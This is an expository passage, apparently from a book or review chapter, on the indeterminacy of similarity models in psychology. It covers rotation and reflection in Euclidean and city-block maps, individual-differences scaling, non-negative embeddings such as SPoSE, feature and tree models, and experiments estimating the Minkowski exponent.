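Even in the theorems' ideal case, the distances do not determine how the map is rotated. A flat map has one free angle, a three-dimensional map has three, and a map with p dimensions has p(p − 1)/2. With 66 dimensions there are 2,145 free angles, none of which affects the distances.

Because of this freedom, the two researchers could not tell from Euclidean maps whether the volunteer represents width and height or area and shape. Some analysts choose an orientation by a criterion other than fit. Frank notes that Buja and Swayne oriented Euclidean maps using the fact that city-block distances change when a map rotates. This gives a definite answer but adds an assumption about city-block distance that the Euclidean model doesn't contain.

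### City-block maps with the same distances

Even with city-block distance, which is reputed to fix the axes, the representation is not always unique. In 1974, Bortz described sets of points that an analyst can rearrange without changing any of the distances between them. For example, if A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), P at (2, 4) and Q at (3, 1), moving P to (4, 2) and Q to (1, 3) leaves all six distances the same.

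| Pair | P at (2, 4), Q at (3, 1) | P at (4, 2), Q at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| A and P | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| A and Q | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| B and P | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| B and Q | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| P and Q | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

All six distances stay the same, but P and Q swap places in the order on each dimension. If the items were animals and the dimensions were size and fierceness, P would be smaller and fiercer than Q on one map, and larger and milder on the other. The two maps have the same distance function and number of dimensions, and because their distances match, they predict the same similarities under any generalisation curve.

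The rearrangement works because A and B are at most 1 on both dimensions, while P and Q are at least 1 on both. A shortest city-block route from A or B to P or Q can therefore pass through the point (1, 1). For example, the distance from A to P is the 2 from A to (1, 1) plus the 4 from there to P. Swapping each point's two coordinates reflects P and Q across a diagonal line through (1, 1). This keeps their distances from (1, 1) and from each other the same, so their distances to A and B don't change either.

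In a chapter, Frank and W. J. Heiser show that rearrangements of this kind are possible whenever the analyst can divide the items into groups that follow one another in order on every dimension. The order may be ascending or descending on each dimension, but the groups must not overlap except at a shared boundary value. The analyst can then reflect a group about the shared point, which they call a hub. They conclude that such a map supports claims about the arrangement within each group and the overall order of the groups, but not about how the groups are oriented relative to one another.

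An experimenter can guard against this by including items that are high on one attribute and low on the other. For example, a fifth item at (4, 0) is 4 from A, 3 from B, 6 from P and 2 from Q. No point on the rearranged map has all four of those distances, so that map no longer fits. A full grid of rectangles contains many such items. It meets the condition only if one splits off a corner rectangle, such as the smallest. Reflecting the rest then just swaps the two axes. The risk is greater with natural objects, because attributes such as size and strength often rise together.

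### Many nearly equal fits

Even where the best city-block map is unique, the program may not find it, because it can stop at a local minimum, a map that no small change improves. According to *The tunneling method for global optimization in multidimensional scaling* (1996), city-block distance produces many local minima in any number of dimensions. With Euclidean distance, the severity of the problem depends on the data, and the problem disappears if the program can use as many dimensions as the items can span. The tunnelling method looks for a different map with the same stress as the one where the program stopped, then resumes the search from there. In the paper's experiments, the last map it found was often the best one.

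Borg and Leutner's rectangles show how this could affect an interpretation. The bent grid that Frank gives came from a method designed to avoid local minima. In Borg and Leutner's own city-block map of the same ratings, steps in width do not grow with height. The two maps lead to different claims about whether people judge width independently of height, though a local minimum may not be the whole explanation, because the analyses used different procedures. An analyst who runs a program from many starting configurations should therefore compare the maps as well as their stress. If several maps fit almost equally well, the analyst can safely interpret only the features they share.

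### Using differences between people to fix the axes

In 1970 J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published individual-differences scaling, which can fix the axes of a Euclidean map. The method gives everyone the same configuration but lets each person stretch or shrink its axes. For person k, the distance between items x and y in two dimensions is

dₖ(x, y) = √(wₖ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + wₖ₂(x₂ − y₂)²),

where the weights wₖ₁ and wₖ₂ set how much each dimension counts for that person. The analyst estimates the shared coordinates and everyone's weights together, from a separate table of judgements for each person.

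The four rectangles show how this fixes the axes. Suppose one volunteer gives both dimensions a weight of 1, so the rectangles lie at the corners of a square in her space. A second volunteer is twice as sensitive to one dimension, which corresponds to a weight of 4. The table gives his distances in two cases. In the first, the shared axes are width and height, and he stretches width. In the second, they are area and shape, and he stretches area.

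| Pair | Stretched along width | Stretched along area |
|---|---|---|
| Differ only in width | 2 | 1.58 |
| Differ only in height | 1 | 1.58 |
| Small square and large square | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| Wide rectangle and tall rectangle | 2.24 | 1.41 |

Stretching the square along width makes it a rectangle, with unequal sides and equal diagonals, while stretching it along area makes it a rhombus, with equal sides and unequal diagonals. Either pair of axes fits the first volunteer's judgements, but only one pair also fits the second volunteer's distances. In two dimensions, two people are enough to determine the axes if they weight the dimensions in different ratios. If everyone uses the same ratio, the map can be rotated as freely as before.

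Averaging the judgements before scaling can destroy this information. If one volunteer doubles width and another doubles height, the average distance is 1.5 along every side and 2.24 along both diagonals, so the averaged distances again nearly form a square.

The method assumes that people share the same axes and differ only in how much weight they give each axis. If they instead differed in how much they cared about area and shape, the method would return area and shape as the axes. It finds the directions along which people vary, but identifying these with the attributes that each person represents separately requires a further assumption. Spence also warns that almost all programs for this kind of data can stop at a local minimum.

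### Using non-negative dimensions to fix the axes

Another approach fixes the axes by restricting the coordinates. Martin Hebart and colleagues used it in 2020 to find the dimensions behind judgements of everyday objects. Their method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), works on odd-one-out choices from the THINGS project, which has images of 1,854 kinds of object. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million choices, which cover less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

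SPoSE measures similarity by the dot product instead of a distance. To find the dot product of two items, one multiplies their coordinates on each dimension and adds up the results. When a person sees items i, j and k, the probability that she keeps i and j together and rejects k is

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

The program looks for coordinates that make the observed choices probable, while keeping the coordinates small. It minimises

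−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ |xᵢₜ|, with every xᵢₜ ≥ 0,

where xᵢₜ is the coordinate of item i on dimension t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many coordinates to zero, so each object has only a few dimensions with substantial values. It also removes dimensions that do no work. If every object scored 1 on some dimension, for example, every dot product would rise by 1 and no probability would change, so the penalty would eliminate that dimension.

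The choices alone cannot determine the axes, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The table shows three items before and after a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Item | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| B | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| C | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

In both versions the dot product is 4 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 0 for A and C, so both predict that people reject C with probability 0.867, A with probability 0.117 and B with probability 0.016. Only the rule against negative coordinates excludes the rotated version, because C has a negative value on its first dimension. The penalty is larger for the rotated version, whose absolute values sum to 8.49 instead of 7, but it does not exclude that version.

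Non-negativity fixes the axes in this example because A scores zero on one dimension and C scores zero on the other, so any small rotation makes one of their coordinates negative. With only two items, at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the map could rotate by up to 26.6 degrees either way without making any coordinate negative. The orientation would then depend on the penalty, not on people's choices. The penalty is smallest when the rotation moves one of the items onto an axis, and it is the same for either direction of rotation.

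Whether minds follow the non-negativity rule is a separate question. The rule suits attributes that an object has to some degree or not at all, such as being an animal. It fits a scale between opposites, such as cold to hot, less naturally, because a non-negative model needs separate dimensions for cold and hot, while a model with signed coordinates could use one. Researchers who apply SPoSE to language models' choices rely on the same rule.

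### How many dimensions the objects need

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, analysed the 4.7 million choices with a different method and found about half as many dimensions as SPoSE. They first turned the choices into a table of pairwise similarities. If people saw a pair m times and kept it together c times, its similarity is (c + 1)/(m + 2), where the added constants prevent extreme values for pairs that few people saw. The method then looks for a non-negative matrix W, with one row per object and one column per dimension, such that

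S ≈ WWᵀ,

where S is the table of similarities. Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two objects' rows. The choice of axes therefore rests on the same assumption as in SPoSE: multiplying W by any rotation matrix leaves WWᵀ unchanged, and non-negativity is what limits the rotations.

To choose the number of dimensions, the program hides some similarities, fits the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. Mahner and colleagues argue that the usual version of this test tends to select too many dimensions, because the visible entries of a similarity table can largely determine the hidden ones. They therefore keep the visible part sparse. Their procedure selected 35 dimensions, compared with 66 in the published SPoSE model.

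| | New method | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 35 | 66 |
| Correct predictions of new choices | 63.97% | 64.12% |
| Correlation with separate ratings of 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Guessing would be right 33.33 per cent of the time, and people agree with one another on repeated sets of three 67.67 per cent of the time. The two models differ by only 0.15 percentage points, so their predictive accuracy is little reason to think that people represent these objects with 66 dimensions rather than 35. The comparison doesn't establish that people use 35 either, because the new method used the aggregated table while SPoSE used the individual choices, and each has its own criterion for deciding how many dimensions to keep.

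Mahner and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known dimensions. It recovered them accurately when each item belonged to only a few dimensions, and less accurately when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapped, as we would expect if items with zero coordinates fix the axes. With real data, different random starts can give different solutions that fit about equally well, so Mahner and colleagues ran the program 30 times on each data set, matched the dimensions across runs and reported the most typical run. The dimensions were fairly stable, with an average reliability above 0.82 for every data set.

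Stability across runs shows that the program keeps finding the same dimensions under the same assumptions. It does not show that a person uses those dimensions, even if they are easy to name. Mahner and colleagues warn that when a model has too many dimensions, the extra ones can look meaningful even though they reflect only noise.

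## Can features or trees fit the same judgements as a space?

A list of features or a tree can often fit a table of similarities as well as a map does. A feature model describes each item by which properties it has and which it lacks, and the similarity of two items depends on which properties they share. In an additive tree, the items sit at the ends of branches, and the distance between two items is the length of the path between them.

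Most theories of similarity in the 1970s represented objects as points in a space. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that qualitative features may suit faces or countries better than a few dimensions do. Tversky and Gati describe his alternative, the contrast model, in which the similarity of a to b depends on the features they share, those only a has and those only b has:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

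where A and B are the two sets of features, f adds up the weights of the features in a set, and θ, α and β set how much each part counts. With α and β at zero, only shared features matter, which gives the common-features model. With θ at zero and α equal to β, only differences matter, which gives the distinctive-features model. The total weight of the features on which two items differ behaves like a distance, so we can compare it directly with distances on a map.

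### Four items, all equally unlike

Suppose a volunteer judges a hammer, a tulip, a violin and a whale to be equally different from one another, and an analyst sets every distance between them to 2. At least four descriptions fit these distances.

| Description | Arrangement | Why each pair is 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| City-block map in two dimensions | Hammer (−1, 0), tulip (0, 1), violin (1, 0), whale (0, −1) | Differences on the two dimensions sum to 2 |
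| Euclidean map in three dimensions | Corners of a regular tetrahedron | Each edge is 2 long |
| Features | One private feature of weight 1 for each item | Two private features distinguish each pair |
| Tree | A star with four spokes of length 1 | The path runs along two spokes |

The city-block map implies that the volunteer represents two graded attributes, with the hammer and violin at opposite ends of one and the tulip and whale at opposite ends of the other. The tetrahedron implies three attributes, but its axes can point in any direction. On the feature account, she represents no graded attributes, only a property of each item that the others lack. A researcher might interpret the star as showing that the volunteer puts all four items in one general category with no subgroups.

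The city-block square, the star and the private features are closely related. Frank and Heiser point out that the centre of the square, (0, 0), lies between every pair of corners and is 1 away from each. If we add the centre to the map, four spokes can replace the six direct connections, and the square becomes the star. The length of each spoke is also the weight of a private feature.

Different sets of features can also fit the same judgements. Suppose the volunteer represents the tulip and the whale as living, the violin and the whale as musical (whales sing), and the tulip and the violin as delicate. Every pair still differs on exactly two features. Here the tulip, the violin and the whale each share a feature with each of the other two, whereas with private features no two items have anything in common. If the three yes-or-no answers are used as coordinates, the items lie at four corners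 of a cube that form a regular tetrahedron.

Further items can narrow the choice. A fifth item at distance 1 from all four would fit at the centre of the square, at the hub of the star, or as an object with none of the private features. If the analyst knows the distances, this item excludes the Euclidean map, because no point is closer than 1.22 to all four corners of the tetrahedron. If she knows only their rank order, the item can go at the tetrahedron's centre, because 1.22 is still less than 2. If the fifth item were instead at distance 2 from the others, it would need another spoke, another private feature or a fourth Euclidean dimension, and it would not fit in the city-block plane.

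The square also creates a problem for programs that work from rank order. If ties count as being in order, the square fits any ranking of the similarities among four items with zero stress. Frank and Heiser note that such degenerate solutions, in which the distances take only two values, are more common with city-block and dominance distances than with other Minkowski distances.

### Why counting features is city-block distance

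Let aₜ be 1 if item a has feature t and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₜ be the weight of the feature. The total weight of the features on which two items differ is

d(a, b) = Σ wₜ |aₜ − bₜ|.

This is city-block distance on dimensions that take only two values. The conversion also works in reverse, because any city-block distance is a weighted sum of cuts, and each cut is a feature. On the first dimension of the square, one gap separates the hammer from the rest and another separates the violin from the rest. The second dimension does the same for the whale and the tulip, so the four gaps are the four private features.

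The features that replace a graded dimension form a chain, such as "wider than 1 centimetre" and "wider than 2 centimetres", in which any item with a later feature also has all the earlier ones. Such a chain gives a researcher some reason to report a dimension, but both descriptions produce the same distances.

Swapping a feature's 1s and 0s for every item leaves |aₜ − bₜ| unchanged, so we cannot tell from the judgements which group has the feature. For example, the volunteer could represent the tulip and the whale as living, or the hammer and the violin as man-made, and the judgements would be the same. *Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) describes this as a general property of the distinctive-features model.

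Counting the features that two items don't share gives a city-block distance, so a Euclidean map with a Gaussian curve and enough dimensions can also match a feature list with an exponential curve.

### Trees as a special case

Cutting one branch of an additive tree divides the items into two groups, so each branch corresponds to a feature whose weight is the branch's length. The path between two items consists of the branches that separate them, so its length is the total weight of the features that only one of them has. An additive tree is therefore also a city-block model with two-valued dimensions. It is a special case because the groups defined by any two features must be nested or have no items in common.

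This restriction makes trees easier to rule out than feature lists. Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. For the star, all three sums are 4. If a middle branch of length 1 separates the hammer and the violin from the tulip and the whale, the sums are 4, 6 and 6. Under city-block distance, the four rectangles are 1 apart along the sides and 2 apart along the diagonals, so the sums are 2, 2 and 4, and no tree has these distances. The feature "wide" covers the wide rectangle and the large square, and "tall" covers the tall rectangle and the large square, so the two groups overlap without either containing the other.

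For these rectangles, rank order is enough to rule out a tree. If the volunteer judges both diagonal pairs less alike than all the side pairs, the two diagonals have the largest sum whatever the exact distances are, so no tree can fit. This assumes that less similar pairs are farther apart.

People's ratings of the numbers 0 to 9 as abstract concepts show the same difficulty in real data. Corter and Tversky's tree groups 6 with 3 and 9 as multiples of three, so it can't also group 6 with 2, 4 and 8 as even numbers. The tree explained 62 per cent of the variance. Adding five features that cut across the branches raised this to 90 per cent. Frank and Heiser re-estimated the branch lengths of an additive tree for these ratings and reported a fit of 95 per cent, but they measured fit as the share of the raw sum of squares. A model that put every pair the same distance apart could score well on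 that measure while explaining none of the variance.

### Four dimensions or a set of features

Corter and Tversky asked 39 people to rate the similarity of nine schematic faces, which combined three face shapes with three expressions.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Map in two dimensions | 56% |
| Map in three dimensions | 69% |
| Map in four dimensions | 99% |
| Additive tree | 58% |
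| Tree with features that cut across branches | 99% |

If none of the three expressions lies between the other two, they form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. The three shapes need two more. The tree with cross-cutting features instead has one feature for each shape, one for each expression and one for each individual face. Corter and Tversky found essentially the same tree in ten random halves of the sample. The tree has 15 free parameters, fewer than half as many as the four-dimensional map. That is a reason to prefer it, but it fits the judgements no better than the map does.

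Even the order of the branches depended on the task. Shape mattered more than expression in the ratings, and the tree divided the faces first by shape. In another experiment, people learned a name for each of the same faces. They more often confused faces with the same expression, and the tree for these confusions divided the faces first by expression.

### Shared features or differences

Researchers who agree to use features can still disagree about whether people judge similarity by the features items share or by those that differ. The table adapts an example from Corter and Tversky. All four faces have the same eyes, nose and mouth, which together count as one feature. Face A also has a beard and glasses, B has a beard and a moustache, C has only a moustache, and D has none of these. Each feature has a weight of 1.

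| Pair | Shared features | Distinctive features | Distinctive features, with private ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A and D | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The two models disagree when given the same features. A and B are more alike than C and D if people count shared features, but less alike if they count differences. In the last column, C has an added private feature of weight 1 and D has one of weight 2, which removes the disagreement. Every distance in that column is 6 minus twice the shared weight, so the distances rank the pairs exactly as the common-features model does.

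The conversion works because the distinctive weight of a pair equals the sum of the two items' total weights minus twice their shared weight. The private features bring each face's total to 3, so only the shared weight can vary from pair to pair. But adding them also changes the researcher's explanation of why the plain face is unlike the others, from having little to share with them in the common-features model to having a substantial property of its own in the distinctive-features model.

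A researcher can also turn differences into shared features by counting shared absences. She replaces "has a beard" with two features, having a beard and lacking one, and gives each the original weight. Two faces share one of these features if both have beards or both lack them, and neither if only one has a beard. The total weight of the features they share is a constant minus the total weight of the original features on which they differ, so the predictions agree again.

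Shmuel Sattath and Tversky published the general result in 1987. As Corter and Tversky summarise it, any table that fits one model also fits the other with the same number of free parameters, provided the analyst can choose different features for the second model, can add a constant to the dissimilarities, and leaves out each item's similarity to itself. They conclude that analysts cannot use goodness of fit to choose between the two models.

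Frank and Heiser object to leaving out self-similarity. Under the common-features model, face A's similarity to itself is 3, while the plain face's similarity to itself is only 1. Under the distinctive-features model, every face is at distance 0 from itself. If every item must be equally similar to itself, the common-features model also needs private features. Analysts seldom fit self-similarities, so this difference rarely shows up in practice.

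A good fit means little if there is no limit on the number of features. Frank and Heiser show that the common-features model can reproduce any table of similarities if each pair of items has its own shared feature, with a weight equal to the pair's similarity. For ten items this takes 45 features, one for each number in the table. The distinctive-features model can do the same if the analyst adds private features and, where necessary, a constant.

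### When the data favour a tree

*Cognitive Geometry* (Glazer and Nakamoto, 1991) compares Euclidean maps, city-block maps and two kinds of tree as models of consumers' similarity judgements. Glazer and Nakamoto distinguish "algebraic" from "geometric" structure and examine when a model's structure reveals the cognitive structure behind the judgements. They conclude that patterns of distances are fundamentally indeterminate, so similarity data may not always reveal the true model. For the hammer, tulip, violin and whale, three different rules (adding graded differences, counting private features and adding branch lengths) produce the same distances. A good fit therefore supports one of these rules only if other evidence excludes the rest.

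Some tables favour one kind of model over another when the analyst limits how complex each can be. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) generated artificial data from either a Euclidean plane or an additive tree, added noise and fitted both models. The model that had generated the data fitted better at every level of noise. They then analysed some twenty real data sets, most of which clearly favoured either a tree or a plane.

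They also found two properties of the data that help tell the models apart. One is the skewness of the distances. In a tree, most pairs belong to different main branches, so most distances are long and a few are short. In a balanced tree of eight items, with distances of 2, 4 and 6, the mean distance is 4.9 and the median is 6. In a plane, moderate distances are common and only items at opposite edges are very far apart. On an evenly spaced 3 by 3 grid, the mean is 1.64 and the median is 1.41.

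The other property is the proportion of triangles that are elongated, meaning that the middle side is closer in length to the longest side than to the shortest. In an ultrametric tree, where every item is equally far from the root, the two longer sides of any triangle are equal, so every triangle is elongated unless all three sides are equal. A high proportion of elongated triangles is therefore evidence for a tree.

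Skewness depends on the generalisation curve. Suppose similarity on the 3 by 3 grid is exp(−2d), and the analyst measures dissimilarity as 1 minus similarity. The curve compresses the long distances, so the mean dissimilarity becomes 0.936 and the median 0.941. The data now skew in the direction typical of a tree, although the items still lie on a flat grid. An analyst who relies on skewness therefore needs reason to think her dissimilarities are proportional to distance.

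A tree that fits better than a plane may still fit no better than a space with more dimensions, as happened with the nine faces. How well a tree fits also depends on the items. Corter and Tversky's additive trees explained 83 per cent of the variance in ratings of 20 kinds of furniture and 82 per cent for 20 sports, but only 58 per cent for the faces. The experimenters had combined every face shape with every expression, and a tree cannot represent both groupings at once. The tree's poor fit to these faces is therefore weak evidence about how people represent the faces they see in daily life.

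## Can an experiment show which distance function is right?

An experiment can favour one distance function over another if the experimenter has independent grounds for deciding where the axes lie and how judgements change with distance. The most useful comparison is between pairs of items that differ on one attribute and pairs that differ on two, because how much the second difference adds to the total distance depends on the distance function.

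### Single colour patches and split cards

In his 1964 experiments, Shepard varied the size of a circle and the angle of a single radius drawn in it. Ray Hyman and Arnold Well reported in 1967 that city-block distance suited judgements of certain geometric figures, while Euclidean distance suited judgements of colours. Geometric figures and colours differ in many ways, so in *Perceptual separability and spatial models* (1968) Hyman and Well kept the same colour attributes and changed how easily people could tell them apart.

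Their patches all had the same red hue and varied in lightness and in chroma, the strength of the colour. In one set, each card had a single patch that varied in both. In another, each card had two patches, the left varying only in lightness and the right only in chroma. They prepared circles in the same two ways. Each set had eight cards, whose values on the two attributes formed an octagon, with four levels of each attribute.

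Eight participants placed seven cards nearer to or farther from a standard card according to how similar they looked to it, and each card served as the standard in turn. Hyman and Well converted the placements into distances, fitted a two-dimensional Euclidean map for each session, and compared the map's distances with the originals. If someone follows the city-block rule, which adds up the differences on the two attributes, the map makes the 8 pairs that differ on one attribute too far apart relative to the 20 that differ on both. A rank statistic, z, measures this pattern, and without noise it should be 0 for someone who follows the Euclidean rule and 4.0 for someone who follows the city-block rule.

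| Cards | Median z | Variance the flat Euclidean map explains |
|---|---|---|
| One colour patch | 0.9 | 95.4% |
| Two patches, one attribute each | 4.0 | 88.9% |
| One circle | 3.9 | 86.1% |
| Two circles, one attribute each | 4.0 | 82.6% |

Splitting the attributes between two patches moved judgements of colour from the Euclidean pattern to the city-block one. However, some participants judging circles had noticed over many sessions that there were only four sizes and four angles. One of them numbered the sizes and the angles from 1 to 4 and judged dissimilarity by counting steps, which produces city-block distances however the circles look to him.

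Hyman and Well ran a second experiment with fewer sessions, in which most participants saw only three cards at a time. For the 12 people whose results they report from this procedure, the median z was 0.4 for single colour patches, 2.7 for split colour cards and 1.6 for single circles. Single and split colour cards still differed, but by less than before. The judgements were also noisier, and Hyman and Well thought noise moved the results away from city-block distance. They suggested a continuum of rules instead of two distinct kinds.

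The experiment is good evidence that the rule depends on how people see the attributes, not only on which attributes they are. It is weaker evidence about how people represent a single colour, because a split card shows two objects, so a participant can compare the left patches, compare the right patches and add the results.

### Why two criteria can disagree

The two criteria in the table differ greatly in how clearly they separate the single patches from the split cards. The z statistic depends on which pairs the Euclidean map gets wrong, while the variance explained depends on how large the errors are. On an evenly proportioned octagon, a flat Euclidean map would explain about 92 per cent of the variance in the judgements of a person who followed the city-block rule perfectly. A person who followed the Euclidean rule with some noise could easily score lower. Hyman and Well considered variance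 explained an insensitive criterion.

The z statistic uses only the order of the errors, so a person with an exponent of 1.5 and no noise in their judgements would also reach the maximum on this octagon. A score of 4.0 is evidence against Euclidean distance, but it does not show that city-block distance is right. Hyman and Well's third criterion was more direct, and used the octagon's right-angled triangles with sides of 2 and 4. The longest side of these triangles should be 6 under city-block distance, 4.47 under Euclidean distance and 4 under dominance distance. This criterion also classed single colour patches as Euclidean and the other sets as city-block.

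Different criteria can even support different distance functions. In one experiment, Euclidean distance gave lower stress than city-block distance, both for rectangles and for figures that varied in brightness and size. But city-block distance did slightly better in a regression test on the figures that varied in brightness and size. A regression on the differences along each attribute can keep the items at fixed positions, whereas a scaling program moves them to improve the fit.

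How well the program searches can also change which distance function appears to fit best. *A Variable Neighborhood Search Algorithm for Multidimensional Scaling in Arbitrary Norm* (Caporossi and Taboubi, 2005) fitted the Morse code confusions by minimising the sum of squared errors. With Euclidean distance, almost every run ended at 159.0. With city-block distance, a basic search from many random starts typically ended at 163.0, but the best run of an improved search reached 153.5. An analyst using the basic search would probably have chosen Euclidean distance, but the improved search would have led them to choose city-block.

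### Recovering a known exponent

Simulations can show whether the best-fitting exponent is the true one. Caporossi and Taboubi placed 20 points in a plane and computed the distances between them with an exponent of 1 or 2 (Euclidean distance). They either left the distances unchanged or altered each one at random by up to 5 or 10 per cent, then fitted maps with a range of exponents. An exponent of 2 fitted worse than the exponents just below and above it in every case except noise-free Euclidean data. With noise, it therefore fitted worse even when it was the true exponent.

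They suspect that rotation explains the result. With any exponent other than 2, rotating the map changes the distances between points, so the program can rotate it to fit some of the noise. An analyst who chooses the exponent with the lowest stress could therefore reject Euclidean distance when it is correct.

*Identification of the Minkowski Parameter for Multidimensional Scaling* (2008) used the same kind of search to look for rules for choosing the exponent. It confirmed some of Shepard's 1974 claims and qualified others. The simulations never determined the exponent precisely, but they gave good estimates except in two dimensions or with very noisy data, where they could not find it at all. The failure in two dimensions is unsurprising, because each exponent below 2 has a near-equivalent above 2 on a rotated map.

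Most of the classic experiments used two attributes, so this restriction applies to them if the analyst lets the program place the points freely. Hyman and Well's main comparison was less affected, because they knew which cards differed on one attribute and which on two. Raymond Horton found a related dependence on the axes in 1974, when he proved five theorems about the effects of assuming the wrong exponent. All five hold if the true and fitted maps have the same axes, but if the axes differ, four hold only in the Euclidean case. Horton then ran a simulation to test whether stress can be used to detect a wrong exponent (*The effects of incorrect specification of the Minkowski metric*, 1975).

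### Bayesian estimates of the exponent

Instead of choosing the exponent with the lowest stress, an analyst can calculate how probable each value is, given the judgements. Lee, in *Three Case Studies in the Bayesian Analysis of Cognitive Models* (2008), treated the exponent r as an unknown, like the coordinates. His model assumes that each person's rating of items i and j is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ) + noise,

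where dᵢⱼ is the Minkowski distance with exponent r. Before seeing the data, he treated every value of r from 0 to 2 as equally probable. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of r and coordinates, in proportion to their probability given the ratings, and the share of draws near a value of r estimates the probability of that value. The method takes account of all plausible maps and not just the best one, so an exponent gains less from fitting well only with a few special arrangements of points.

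| Items | Expected kind of dimensions | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Ten spectral colours | Integral | About 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Nine circles with radial lines | Separable | Centred near 1.0 |
| Eight rectangles with interior lines | Separable | Slightly below 1.0 |

These estimates agree with the earlier experiments. Lee used each person's ratings separately because he found that averaging across people made inferences about the exponent unreliable. For example, suppose half the participants judge rectangles only by width and the other half only by height. No participant combines the two dimensions, but their average dissimilarity is half the width difference plus half the height difference, which is a city-block distance.

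The estimates also depend on Lee's assumptions. He excluded exponents above 2 because, apart from dominance distance, he found them hard to interpret psychologically. In two dimensions, each exponent below 2 has a nearly equivalent one above 2, so this restriction chooses between them without using the data. When he allowed larger exponents for the colours, the most probable value stayed below 2, but values above 2 also became plausible. Lee also acknowledges that the exponential curve may suit direct ratings less well than confusions or generalisation.

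In later simulations, Okada and Shigemasu found that this approach, which estimates r along with the coordinates, could recover the correct exponent. A technical difficulty remains, because rotating a map leaves its distances unchanged when r is exactly 2 but not when r is 1.5. Another Bayesian approach treats r = 2 and r = 1.5 as separate models, each with its own constraints on the coordinates, and compares their probabilities. It represents separable dimensions with 1.5 instead of the city-block exponent of 1 because two different city-block maps can have exactly the same distances.

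For the rectangles with interior lines, which 50 people had rated, the two-dimensional model with r = 1.5 received almost all the probability. For the colours, the calculations with r = 1.5 did not settle on a stable answer, so no comparison was possible. The rectangle result counts strongly against Euclidean distance in models with up to three dimensions, the most tested. It cannot show that r is 1 rather than 1.5, because the comparison did not include r = 1.

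### Predicting double changes from single ones

Animal experiments can test a distance function without a scaling program. In *Integrality/Separability of Stimulus Dimensions and Multidimensional Generalization in Pigeons* (2010), Soto and Wasserman trained pigeons to respond to one image and measured how much they responded to others. Four birds saw a circle that varied in size and in the tilt of a line through it. Another four saw an aeroplane rotated about two axes, which Soto and Wasserman expected to be integral dimensions. Each group saw 36 images, with six levels of each dimension.

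If responding falls to g₁ after a change in one attribute alone and to g₂ after a change in the other alone, the exponential curve predicts that after both changes it falls to

g₁₂ = exp(−[(−ln g₁)^r + (−ln g₂)^r]^(1/r)).

The logarithms convert responses into distances, the Minkowski formula combines them, and the exponential converts the result back into a response. If each change alone halves responding, both together should reduce it to 0.25 of its original level under city-block distance, 0.375 under Euclidean distance and 0.5 under dominance distance. City-block distance fitted best for circle size and line tilt, and Euclidean distance for the rotated aeroplane.

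This test cannot separate the exponent r from the curve. If the curve is exp(−d^q), the same formula holds with r/q in place of r, so the responses determine only the ratio r/q. As with the 2 by 2 grid, a fall to 0.25 fits both city-block distance with an exponential curve and Euclidean distance with a Gaussian. The difference between the two groups is more secure, since the exponent is higher for the rotated aeroplane than for the circles if both groups have the same curve.

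Additional comparisons along a single attribute can determine q. Suppose an attribute has three evenly spaced levels, two steps are twice as long as one, and one step on either attribute gives a similarity of 0.368. The similarity after two steps on the same attribute then determines the curve, and the similarity after one step on each attribute determines the exponent.

| Two steps on one attribute | One step on each | Curve | r |
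|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.135 | exp(−d) | 1 |
| 0.135 | 0.243 | exp(−d) | 2 |
| 0.018 | 0.135 | exp(−d²) | 2 |
| 0.018 | 0.018 | exp(−d²) | 1 |
| 0.135 | 0.018 | exp(−d) | 0.5 |

In the last row, one step on each attribute makes items less alike than two steps on a single attribute. This requires an exponent r below 1. With r = 0.5, one step on each attribute gives a distance of (1 + 1)² = 4, while the route through the corner item is 2. This breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance is never longer than a route through a third item.

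### A test that could reject every exponent

The triangle inequality is hard to test by itself. *Features of Similarity* points out that it requires one distance to be no greater than the sum of two others, so neither ranks nor ratings with an arbitrary zero can readily refute it. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 among three items violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

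*Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (Tversky and Gati, 1982) tested the triangle inequality together with segmental additivity, the assumption that distances along a line add up. Suppose item A is a small circle with an upright line and item C is a large circle with a tilted line. Item M has a medium size and a medium tilt. Item K is large like C but upright like A, so it differs from A only in size and from C only in tilt.

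For any exponent of 1 or more, the distance from A to M is at most their difference in size plus their difference in tilt. The same holds for M and C. The two distances together are therefore at most the full difference in size plus the full difference in tilt, which is the distance from A to K plus the distance from K to C:

d(A, M) + d(M, C) ≤ d(A, K) + d(K, C).

If people judge A and M less alike than A and K, and also judge M and C less alike than K and C, their judgements contradict this inequality. The analyst needs only the order of the judgements and doesn't have to know how far apart the levels are. A model in which size and tilt are the two straight axes then can't fit the judgements, whatever curve, spacing or exponent from 1 upwards it uses.

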